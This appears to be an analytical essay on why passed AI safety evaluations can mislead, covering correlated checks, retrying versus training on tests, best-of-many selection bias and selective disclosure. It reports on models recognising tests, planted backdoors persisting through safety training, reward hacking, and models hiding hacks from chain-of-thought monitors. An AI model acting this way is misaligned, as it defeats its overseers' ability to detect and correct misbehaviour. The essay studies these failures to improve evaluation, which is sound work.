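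The choice of conditions is also a filter. Dung and Mai deliberately looked at general failure modes, which may affect many kinds of technique, and left out those specific to one family. That is sensible when looking for shared dangers, but omitting the weaknesses that techniques don't share makes the techniques look more alike than they are. Dung and Mai published the analysis in conference proceedings in July 2026 and describe it as exploratory. It doesn't justify inferring a correlation, but it does identify pairs of techniques worth testing together.

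### Models that recognise a test

Faked good behaviour is the condition that matters most for safety checks. A behavioural evaluation puts a model in some situation and records what it does. If a model can distinguish tests from real use, perhaps because the scenario is artificial or the format is familiar, and behaves better in tests, the results of every behavioural evaluation will be misleading, however different the questions are. Recognising a test does not by itself distort the results, since a safe model may behave the same way in a test as it would anywhere else.

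Dung and Mai cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) that shows how persistent such conditional behaviour can be. The researchers planted a backdoor in a model, a hidden rule that made it misbehave only when its prompt contained a particular trigger. Standard safety training, including training on adversarial prompts, did not reliably remove the rule. The model would have passed any number of tests that lacked the trigger. Because the researchers planted the rule, the experiment doesn't show how often models acquire one by themselves. According to Dung and Mai, the evidence that models may pretend to share their developers' aims is tentative.

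To see how test recognition would affect a series of checks, suppose that 42 of the 900 unsafe models in the batch recognise tests and pass all of them, while the other unsafe models pass each check independently with probability 1/18. Each check still passes about 10% of unsafe models, and any two checks both pass about 5%, as in the reworked example. Safe models pass each check independently with probability 90%.

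| Checks passed in a row | Chance the model is safe if checks are independent | Chance the model is safe if some models recognise tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 64% |
| 3 | 99% | 63% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 58% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 45% |

After the second pass, further passes *lower* the chance that the model is safe. Two checks catch nearly all the ordinary unsafe models, so the unsafe models that remain are mostly those that recognise tests. These pass every check, while safe models fail one check in ten. A model that passes ten checks out of ten is therefore less likely to be safe than one that has taken and passed a single check, and a model that passes nine and fails one is almost certainly safe.

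Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern in a model of police line-ups. Based on experiments with simulated crimes, they assumed that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They added a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, in which case each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses and falls to about 59% with ten.

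A post of the same name on Columbia University's statistics blog, *Too good to be true*, objects that the paper contains no data from real line-ups and that the result probably depends on an independence assumption. The objection also applies to the table of checks. The chance of safety falls there only because test-recognising models pass more reliably than safe ones. If they passed as often as safe models, the chance would level off at about 70% instead of falling. That is still far below 99%, so the limit on what repeated passes can show is a more robust result than the fall.

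### Safety arguments with two legs

Engineers who have to justify a safety claim to a regulator sometimes support it with two lines of argument, or legs, such as testing and mathematical proof. Each leg rests on assumptions, and more evidence of the same kind can't remove doubts about them. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) gives an example in which each leg's assumptions have a 90% chance of being true. The claim has a 90% chance of being true if the assumptions are true, and counts as false otherwise, so one leg gives 81% confidence (0.9 × 0.9).

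Adding a second leg of the same quality raises confidence to 89.1% if both legs' assumptions are false 1% of the time, and to 85.5% if both are false 5% of the time. If they are always false together, confidence stays at 81%. These figures are cautious because Bloomfield and Littlewood assume that two sound legs are no better than one. If two sound legs instead made the claim certain, independent legs would give 97.2%.

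Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, build a fuller model. In it, two legs support the claim that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. In the testing leg, the system runs thousands of test cases, and an oracle, the procedure that decides whether each output is right, finds no failures. In the verification leg, engineers prove that the program meets its specification. The oracle and the specification may each be wrong, and if one is wrong, the other is more likely to be wrong too.

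In one of their examples, each leg alone leaves a 12% doubt about the claim, and the two together leave 4.5%. In another, confidence starts at 80%. Successful verification alone raises it to 96.6%, and successful testing alone raises it to 99.96%, but the two together raise it only to 96.7%. Adding successful verification to successful testing therefore makes the remaining doubt almost ninety times larger.

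The cause is that a successful proof is evidence of a wrong specification. In this example, few programs are perfect, and an imperfect program almost never passes verification against a correct specification. Littlewood and Wright assume that any program passes against an incorrect specification. A successful proof is therefore over a hundred times more probable if the specification is wrong, and it raises the chance of a wrong specification from 0.04% to 3.7%. When the specification is wrong, the oracle is nearly always wrong too, so the clean test results are weak evidence that the program is correct.

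Littlewood and Wright concede that some of the beliefs in this example may be unrealistic, and they take no position on whether real experts' judgements would behave this way. They also prove that successful testing can't lower confidence in the claim that the system *never* fails, because a perfect system is certain to pass. Likewise, if safe AI models passed every check, another pass could never count against a model.

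### When varied evidence confirms less

In philosophy, the variety-of-evidence thesis holds that, other things being equal, more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly. Bovens and Hartmann's result about repeated readings from one instrument was a counterexample, but it assumed that an unreliable instrument gives random readings. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, assume instead that an unreliable source is biased and that all its reports err in the same direction. On this assumption, reports from two fully independent sources always support the hypothesis more than two reports from one source, as long as the reports are about the same things. But if the sources are only partly independent, making them slightly more independent can still weaken the support.

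Testing different consequences of the hypothesis is less dependable. In one of Claveau and Grenier's examples, a hypothesis starts at 50% and has two possible effects. Each effect appears 33% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1% of the time if it is false. When a source that is probably reliable reports the first effect, belief in the hypothesis rises to 79%. If the same source then reports the second effect, belief falls to 67%. The two effects would seldom appear together even if the hypothesis were true, so a biased source becomes the more likely explanation. The probability that the source is biased towards positive reports rises from 8% to 39% after the first report and to 67% after the second. If a separate source of the same quality had reported the second effect, belief in the hypothesis would have risen to 93%.

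Claveau and Grenier conclude that the thesis is at best a rule of thumb with exceptions. The example suggests that, for AI evaluators, changing the method can be more useful than changing the topic. If the same AI model grades every answer, ten sets of questions on ten kinds of harm all depend on that model's grading.

### Telling a shared weakness from a filter

A shared weakness and a filter can produce the same association between two checks. Among the unsafe models in the reworked example, the odds ratio between A and B is 17. A filter with a selection odds ratio of 17 would produce the same odds ratio even if the checks were independent.

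Researchers can distinguish a shared weakness from a correlation created by filtering if they choose a set of systems with known faults before anyone sees a result, run every check on all of them, and keep every result. In the complete set, the correlation created by filtering will disappear and the shared weakness will remain. Knight and Leveson used this design. They ran every program on every input and used a reference program to determine which outputs were wrong. They also gave each program a different set of 200 acceptance tests, because a common set could have filtered the same faults out of every program.

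The programs were still filtered, since each had to pass acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson suggest that debugging and testing may remove a programmer's unique mistakes more readily than common ones. If so, tested systems will share more of their remaining weaknesses than untested ones do, and evaluators should run the comparison on both.

AI evaluators could train models with planted faults, such as hidden triggers, then run every check on every model, even those that have already failed one, and record the results. This would take a manageable number of models if the shared weakness is common. With 200 unsafe models and two checks that each miss 10% of them, an average of two models would pass both checks if the checks were independent, compared with ten if they shared the weakness in the reworked example. Six or more models would pass both checks less than 2% of the time if the checks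 were independent, and over 90% of the time if they shared that weakness.

Results from planted faults apply only to the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant, and the faults most likely to fool every check may be ones that nobody has discovered. Rare joint failures are also hard to measure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independent failures for software that must almost never fail. To show with 95% confidence that two checks together miss fewer than one unsafe model in a million, evaluators would need to test about three million unsafe models and find none that passed both checks.

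## What a passed test is worth after failed attempts

The examples so far began with a finished model, but in practice developers react to test results. If a model fails, they can discard it and train another, or keep training the same one until it passes. Either way they end up with a model that passed, but the pass may be much better evidence in the first case than in the second.

### Retrying and training on the test

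The AI safety researcher Matt MacDermott argued for this difference in March 2025 from three premises. The first is that developers have a list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one with the aims they intended, but most of the ideas are bad, and one picked at random produces an aligned model 10% of the time. The second is that they have a fairly good test, which 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. These are the numbers for check A, with "aligned" in place of "safe".

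The third premise is that the test is easy to circumvent. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. MacDermott supposes that any model that fails the test, whether aligned or misaligned, has almost the same weights as some model of the same kind that passes.

Suppose the developers save the test for the end of training. If the model fails, they throw it away, pick another idea at random and start again. As with check A, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned, however many attempts come before it. Because 18% of models pass, the developers need between five and six attempts on average to get one that passes.

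Suppose the developers instead add a penalty for failing the test to the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. Training changes the weights in small steps, and by the third premise, a small change is enough to make a misaligned model pass while it stays misaligned, so the penalty will probably do that. If this happens every time, every model passes, and the chance that a passing model is aligned is still 10%. MacDermott presents this outcome as likely rather than proven, because nobody can be sure how a penalty will affect training.

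He illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate "I want a million pounds". The first person who can do it probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster offering the money to the first person who can say this in French, and the first passer-by looks up the translation. Both use the same test, but Bob's winner is no more likely to speak French than anyone else on the street.

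MacDermott argues that a test keeps its error rates when developers discard the models that fail it, because they are only selecting among models they would have produced anyway. This is his answer to the objection that Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being useful once people optimise for it, seems to rule out discarding failures as well as training against the test. He was arguing against the view that developers who detect misalignment can only pause AI development or train against the detector.

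The benefit of retrying still depends on how many models are aligned and how much more likely they are to pass than misaligned ones. If 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass, a pass raises the chance of alignment to only about 2%. MacDermott also concedes that real developers don't pick ideas at random. They use earlier scores to decide what to try next, and they usually want the highest score they can get, which introduces other errors. He thinks these are much less of a problem than training on the test, as experience with ordinary machine learning suggests.

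### When training on the test wins

A reply on the Alignment Forum, the website where MacDermott had posted his argument, accepts that training on a test usually makes it a worse test. It denies that this is enough to show that retrying is better. Whatever the training method, the odds of alignment after a pass are the base-rate odds times the likelihood ratio of a pass. Training on the test can change this ratio, but it can also change the base rate, and only the product of the two matters. The following cases use invented numbers:

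| Method and result | Base rate | Aligned models that pass | Misaligned models that pass | Likelihood ratio | Chance a passing model is aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the test back | 10% | 90% | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| Train on it, and models only learn to pass | 10% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 10% |
| Train on it, and somewhat more models are aligned | 25% | 90% | 30% | 3 | 50% |
| Train on it, and many more models are aligned | 50% | 90% | 30% | 3 | 75% |
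| Train on it, and honest models fail more often | 50% | 60% | 90% | 0.67 | 40% |

The second row is MacDermott's scenario. The third row is the break-even point, where the likelihood ratio falls to a third of its old value and the base-rate odds have to triple to make up for it. In the fourth row, training on the test gives better odds. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 3, but the base-rate odds rise from 1:9 to 1:1, so the odds after a pass are 3:1 instead of 1:1. Getting a pass also takes fewer attempts on average, because 60% of models pass instead of 18%.

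In the last row, a pass is evidence *against* alignment, and the developers would do better to skip the test and use the first model they train. This could happen if a test rewarded models for confessing few mistakes. A mostly aligned model might admit some small mistakes, while a misaligned model could deny making any.

Training on even a very weak test could raise the base rate of aligned models. The reply's example is asking the model whether it is aligned. Developers could ask this while the model is still too weak to deceive them well, keep only a model that passes, and then build up its abilities with training that is easier for honest models than for dishonest ones. By the end, almost any model would say that it is aligned, so the final answer is little evidence of alignment. But if models tend to keep the values they acquire, more of them may really be aligned.

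The reply also questions how much follows from the third premise. Even if passing and failing models have nearly the same weights, the rest of the loss may be lower for one than for the other. If it is ten units lower for the misaligned model that fails, a one-unit penalty for failing won't change much. If it is nearly equal for the two, the same penalty could well push training towards the misaligned model that passes. Developers would also often restart training from scratch with the penalty included, and then its effect early in training may matter more than which models have similar weights at the end.

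Holding a test back doesn't guarantee it stays accurate either. The training data may contain similar tests, and a capable model may get round a test it has never trained on, for instance by recognising that it is being tested. The reply also imagines training runs that cost $10 billion each, of which a company might discard only a few. A developer who can afford only one run may have to use the model even if it fails, so the base rate matters more than the quality of the test.

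I don't think either side's evidence can settle the dispute, because the answer depends on two quantities that neither side measures.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) is a step towards measuring one of them, the base rate. It introduces a mathematical framework for working out which pressures in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, make a given trait more common.

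Training on the test leaves developers knowing less about their models, even when it makes the models better. A developer who keeps the test out of training and trusts its error rates can estimate how many models are aligned from the share that pass. If 18% pass, about 10% are aligned. After training on the test, the old error rates no longer apply. A pass rate of 60% fits the fourth row of the table, where 75% of passing models are aligned. It fits equally well if still only 10% of all models are aligned and 57% of misaligned models have learned to pass. In that case, only 15% of passing models are aligned.

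Distinguishing these cases requires a second measure that the developers haven't trained on. Researchers could plant faults in models, choose several methods of detecting those faults, and train against only one. They would then measure how much less often the models misbehave, and how much worse the other methods become at catching the misbehaviour that remains. If the other methods get worse too, keeping one of them out of training offers less protection than it seems to.

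### A penalty on written reasoning

Google has published figures from a training run in which something like this happened by accident. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a person or another model can read it for signs of misbehaviour, often reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it earns a high score in training through a shortcut, such as writing a program that passes the automatic tests without doing the job.

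Researchers had warned that training could spoil this measure. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, argued that developers should never train a model on the method they use to detect its misbehaviour. He was discussing an OpenAI paper which found that when training puts enough pressure on models' reasoning, they learn to hide their intentions in it and still do a substantial amount of reward hacking. A few months later, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, described reading models' reasoning as a promising but possibly fragile way to oversee them, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

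In Google's case, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes there. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. They describe a small training run that was not part of any production model:

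| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The solutions suggest that hacking became more common during the run, although anyone judging by the model's reasoning would have thought it had become much rarer.

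The last row of the table allows a rough estimate of how much the measure deteriorated, if reasoning that doesn't mention a hack counts as a pass and honest solutions always pass. Hacked solutions passed 11.2% of the time at the start and 36.4% at the end, so the likelihood ratio of a pass fell from about 8.9 to 2.7. This is close to the fall from 9 to 3 in the invented example where training on the test wins, but here the base rate of hacks seems to have risen. If 10% of solutions were hacks at the start and the 26% increase applies to their number, the share of hacks among solutions with clean-looking reasoning would have risen from 1.2% to 5%.

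On the same assumption, the number of hacks that the model openly discussed fell by only about 10%. The 61% is a fall in the frequency of certain terms. A model can use those terms less often without hiding more of its hacks, so the 61% is not the share of hacks that became hidden.

Google compared this run with a similar one from after it had stopped the reasoning from being visible in this way. In the later run, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is decent evidence that the penalty caused the fall in the first run. It is not evidence that the penalty caused the extra hacking, since reinforcement learning can reward successful shortcuts with or without a penalty on the reasoning. The figures also don't show that the model was deliberately concealing anything, since training may have made some kinds of sentence rarer. The reasoning still mentioned nearly two thirds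 of the hacks at the end, so the measure still had some value.

Other accidents of this kind have had less visible effects. OpenAI found that in some of its training runs, the grading models could read the reasoning of the models they graded. Its report, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (CoT means chain of thought), found no clear loss of monitorability, which is how well an overseer can identify what a model is doing. OpenAI could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expects that enough training pressure on the reasoning would damage monitorability. Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis in its outside assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

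*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* reports that the same kind of error affected about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and argues that this significantly reduces confidence in what the model's reasoning reveals. That seems right even if the reasoning is undamaged, because developers still need separate evidence of that.

Such evidence exists, but it has limits. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by researchers at OpenAI, presents evaluations that can catch simple models deliberately trained to obscure their reasoning, but they might miss a subtler loss of monitorability. Google's and OpenAI's results may also differ because the pressure differed in strength and target. Google penalized hacking, which is exactly what someone reading the reasoning would be looking for.

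Developers can't protect the measure just by avoiding penalties on it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better before reinforcement learning can also reason better without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's ability to control what its reasoning contains. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any other current model, but nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet.

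### When attempts are not independent

Holding the test back avoids these problems, but MacDermott's figure of 50% also requires each attempt to have the same known chance of success, whatever happened to the earlier ones. One reader of his post doubted this because alignment might be easy, in which case many of the ideas will work, or hard, in which case almost none will. A reader of the reply similarly objected that the same community produces all the ideas, and that successive training runs may differ only in a few settings. The difficulty of alignment is then a common cause of success or failure in every attempt, much as the difficulty of an input was for Knight and Leveson's programs.

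Suppose that either half of all training ideas work or only 1% do, and that the two possibilities are equally likely beforehand. The test has the same error rates as before. If half the ideas work, a model passes 50% of the time, and a passing model is aligned 90% of the time. If 1% work, a model passes 10.8% of the time, and a passing model is aligned only 8.3% of the time.

A pass on the first attempt gives a 75% chance of alignment:

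*(0.5 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.9) / (0.5 + 0.108) = 0.459 / 0.608 = 0.75*

For a pass on the sixth attempt, each possibility has to be weighted by the chance that it would produce five failures in a row. That is 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, if half the ideas work, and 0.892⁵, or 56.5%, if 1% do. The failures therefore make it much more likely that alignment is hard, and the chance that the passing model is aligned is only 25%:

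| Failures before the pass | Chance that half the ideas work, before the pass | Base rate for the next attempt | Chance the passing model is aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25.5% | 75% |
| 1 | 36% | 18.6% | 67% |
| 2 | 24% | 12.7% | 57% |
| 3 | 15% | 8.3% | 45% |
| 5 | 5% | 3.6% | 25% |
| 10 | 0.3% | 1.1% | 9% |

The pass has a likelihood ratio of 9 in every row. The rows differ because each failure lowers the developers' estimate of the base rate, though it doesn't make the remaining ideas any worse. If the developers had known from the start that 25.5% of ideas work, and the attempts were independent, a pass would mean a 75% chance that the idea works, whether the pass came on the first attempt or the eleventh.

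The effect is much stronger if the developers keep retrying one idea. In the extreme case, an idea always produces aligned models or never does, and the test's errors are independent. With MacDermott's base rate of 10%, the odds that the model is aligned after five failures and then a pass would be 1 to 59,049, so the pass would almost certainly be an error.

Retrying can still be useful. In the example with two possibilities, a pass raises the chance of alignment from 50% to 90% if alignment is easy, and from 1% to 8.3% if it is hard. The reply to MacDermott recommends using a good test mainly to learn which training ideas to abandon, rather than retrying until something passes. This only works if developers record the failures.

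Outsiders need that record too. Suppose a company announces that its new model has passed the test but doesn't say how many earlier models failed. Someone who assumes this was the first attempt will put the chance of alignment at 75%. If the company would have kept retrying until a model passed, a pass was certain whether alignment is easy or hard, so the announcement isn't evidence for either. The right figure is then the average of 90% and 8.3%, or 49%. An employee who knows about five discarded models should put it at 25%.

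## Choosing the best result and publishing only some

MacDermott's developers stop at the first model that passes. When a test gives a score instead of a pass or fail, developers often make several candidates and keep the one that scores highest. This is usually a sensible way to choose a model, but its score tends to overstate how good the model is.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a developer tests 27 versions of a model that are in fact equally good. Each score is the true quality plus a random error, which depends on things like which questions the test happened to include. Any one score is right on average. The highest score isn't, because it belongs to the version with the luckiest error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest score is too high by these amounts on average, measured in standard errors (the typical size of the error in one score):

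| Equally good candidates | Average overstatement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Going from one candidate to ten inflates the best result about as much as going from ten to 1,000.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, proved that choosing the candidate with the highest estimate produces this kind of disappointment even when the candidates differ in quality. Their proof compares the truly best candidate, B, with the highest-scoring candidate, C. C's score is at least as high as B's, and C's true quality is no higher than B's, so C's error (score minus true quality) is at least as large as B's. B's error averages zero because each candidate's score is right on average. C's error therefore averages at least zero, and exactly zero only if the truly best candidate always gets the highest score.

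Real differences between candidates make the overstatement smaller. Suppose true quality varies among them with standard deviation τ, the standard error of each score is σ, and both are normally distributed. If c is the figure in the table for that number of candidates, then

*average overstatement = c × σ² / √(σ² + τ²)*

When τ is zero, this is c × σ. When τ equals σ, the best of 27 scores is about 2.8 standard errors above the group's average. Half of that lead is real, so the developer has found a better model but has also overstated how good it is.

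### Twenty-seven variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by users' votes. A user enters a prompt and votes for the better of the answers from two unnamed models, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the site let some companies test unreleased variants privately, with no obligation to publish the scores. They counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the site's leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with these companies on the leaderboard.

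The researchers couldn't see the scores of Meta's variants, so they submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the site's operators that they were identical. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about plus or minus 21 points. If these are 95% margins, the standard error is about 11 points and a 17-point gap is unremarkable. With this much noise, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would score about 22 points too high on average, more than the gap between the two copies.

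The team also submitted two different variants of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The 38-point gap is a little over twice its standard error, so it probably isn't all luck.

Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect of private testing, but their figures conflict. In a summary, testing ten variants raises the best score by about 100 points, while in the main text testing 20 variants raises it by about 50. With a standard error of 11 points, the best of 20 equally good variants would gain only about 20 points from luck. The simulated variants must therefore differ in quality, unless the simulated votes were much noisier than the real ones. If the 50-point figure is right and the noise is the same as in the experiment, the formula above implies that about eight of those points are overstatement and the other 42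 are a real advantage with Arena voters.

LMArena, which runs the site, replied that the simulation was flawed because some variants really are better than others. It compared the complaint to calling a basketball star's shooting percentage unfair because he comes from the same league as everyone else. It also said that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, and that a company that submits more tests isn't treating its rivals unfairly.

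The first point is partly right, since picking a better variant is legitimate, but part of the chosen variant's score is luck. Publishing only the released model's score doesn't remove that luck if the company chose the model for its score and the same votes still count towards it. Votes cast after the choice don't have this bias, so if half the votes behind a public score are new, half the overstatement remains. As for fairness, the experiment with identical copies shows that a company with more entries has an advantage even if its models are no better.

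Chatbot Arena ranks models by which answers people prefer, which is a loose measure of capability, so the episode doesn't show that any model was less safe than it appeared. But choosing the best of many results can bias safety measurements in the same way. Suppose a developer tests 27 checkpoints, or saved versions from a training run, on 1,000 dangerous requests each, and every checkpoint has a true compliance rate of 2%. A typical checkpoint will comply with 20 requests, but the best will comply with only about 12. If the developer picks that checkpoint and publishes its result, the reported rate will be about 1.2%.

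Testing the chosen checkpoint on 1,000 new requests would bring the figure back to about 2%. This corrects for chance errors, but picking the highest score can also favour checkpoints that recognise tests, and those will do well on the new requests too.

### Antidepressant trials

A company that tests 27 variants and publishes one score has withheld the other 26. Readers seldom find out how much such omissions matter, because they would need the complete set of results for comparison. Such a set exists in medicine, because a company that wants to sell a drug in the United States has to submit its trial results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whether or not a journal publishes them.

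*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the results published in medical journals. The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients.

| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
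| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published trial would have seen positive results in 48 of 51, or 94%. The FDA judged 38 of all 74 trials positive, or 51%. Unpublished trials account for only part of the difference. If the journals had published the same 51 trials with the FDA's conclusions, 37 of them, or 73%, would have been positive. The rest comes from 11 trials whose published versions presented a disappointing result as a success.

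The average effect of the drugs was 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's files. The drugs still did better than placebos in the full data, so the filter had exaggerated a real benefit. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Either way, a reader who checked each published article for statistical errors would not have found the 22 missing trials.

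### When silence should count as bad news

Readers might correct for selective publication by being suspicious. If good results get published, a missing result is probably bad, and anyone who understands this will rate a silent company lower. Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) showed that under some conditions this suspicion is enough to force full disclosure.

Suppose five AI developers have taken the same safety test, with scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Each can publish its score or say nothing, but none can lie. If nobody publishes, outsiders assume that each developer has the average score of 60. The developers with 80 and 100 do better by publishing. The three that remain silent now average 40, so the one with 60 publishes as well. The last two average 30, so the one with 40 publishes, and everyone can work out the remaining score even though no law requires disclosure.

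The argument needs outsiders to know that each developer has a score. In practice they often don't know which tests a developer has run, and then silence has an innocent explanation. The economist Ronald Dye analysed this case in 1985. For a simple version, suppose true scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a developer has run the test with probability *q*. Developers publish any score above some level *t* and hide the rest. The silent group then contains developers who never ran the test, with an average of 1/2, and developers who are hiding a bad score, with an average of *t*/2. A developer whose score is exactly *t* must gain nothing by publishing, so *t* has to equal the average of the whole silent group:

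*t = [(1 − q)/2 + qt²/2] / [(1 − q) + qt]*

The solution is

*t = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q))*

On a scale of 0 to 100, that gives these results:

| Chance that a developer ran the test | Scores that stay hidden | Share of silent developers who are hiding a score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 47 | 11% |
| 50% | Below 41 | 29% |
| 90% | Below 24 | 68% |
| 99% | Below 9 | 90% |
| 100% | None | n/a |

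If readers have even a small doubt about whether a developer ran the test, developers with the worst results can benefit from withholding them. For example, if 99% of developers ran the test, one that scored 3 can stay silent and be judged as if it had scored 9.

Outsiders in this model judge silent developers correctly on average because they know *q*, but a wrong estimate of *q* would mislead them. For example, if they believed that 20% of developers ran the test when 90% did, they would credit silent developers with an average score of 47, when the true average is 29.

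How many tests a developer ran matters as much as whether it ran any. Suppose a model has the 10% base rate from the earlier examples, the checks are independent with a likelihood ratio of 9, and the developer publishes every pass and no fails. Outsiders see two passes. If the developer ran two checks, the chance that the model is safe is 90%. If it ran three, one failed, and the chance is 50%. If it ran four, two failed, and the chance is 10%. The published evidence is the same in all three cases. Outsiders could tell them apart if the developer published a list of its tests before running any.

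People can also be too trusting when they know that information is being withheld. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a laboratory game in which one player knew a number and could reveal it or stay silent, and the other had to guess it. When the first player stayed silent, the guessers knew that player was withholding the number, but they still guessed too high on average.

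### What AI developers report

No public body has a complete record of AI safety tests, so nobody can repeat Turner's comparison for AI. Researchers can check published documents for gaps, but they can't tell from the documents what explains the gaps. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 68 papers on how developers report evaluations and found recurring complaints that readers couldn't reproduce results, couldn't find or interpret them, and had too little evidence to hold anyone to account for risks.

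They then filled in a standard reporting form for some existing models. For OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct, an open model, the form has one safety score, 80.6, with no metric recorded, and nothing under third-party risk assessment. For Qwen3-4B-Base, another open model, both the safety and third-party sections are empty. These are small models, and developers have less reason to safety-test a base model, which hasn't yet had the training that turns it into an assistant. The forms are therefore weak evidence about system cards, the long technical reports that leading companies publish with their strongest models. But they do illustrate the disclosure problem, since "not available" could mean that nobody ran a test or that nobody published the result.

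Large companies also leave gaps in what they disclose. The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, scores AI companies out of 100 on their disclosures. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The set of companies and the questions also changed, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that individual companies became more secretive.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was able to compare the public and private versions of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In the public version, released in August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was a speed-up of just below two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than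 too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The public statement was defensible, and the difference is small compared with the one Turner found. But the statement left out how close the estimate was to the line, which a reader worried about that line would most want to know. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

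### What outside evaluators may publish

METR could make this comparison because AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators work inside them. How much the public learns depends on what the evaluators may publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that both companies privately sought significant control over publication because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets. A person familiar with the companies' earlier dealings with evaluators pointed out that the information a company most wants to protect can be what outsiders need to judge a model's risk.

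Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*. A team of METR's staff would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can require redactions of some sensitive findings. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce set out its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo Research's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

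| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company can do | Redact non-public information | Request redaction of confidential information, including evidence for conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator can say about it | That Anthropic redacted something, and whether findings depended significantly on it | How redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them | Whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

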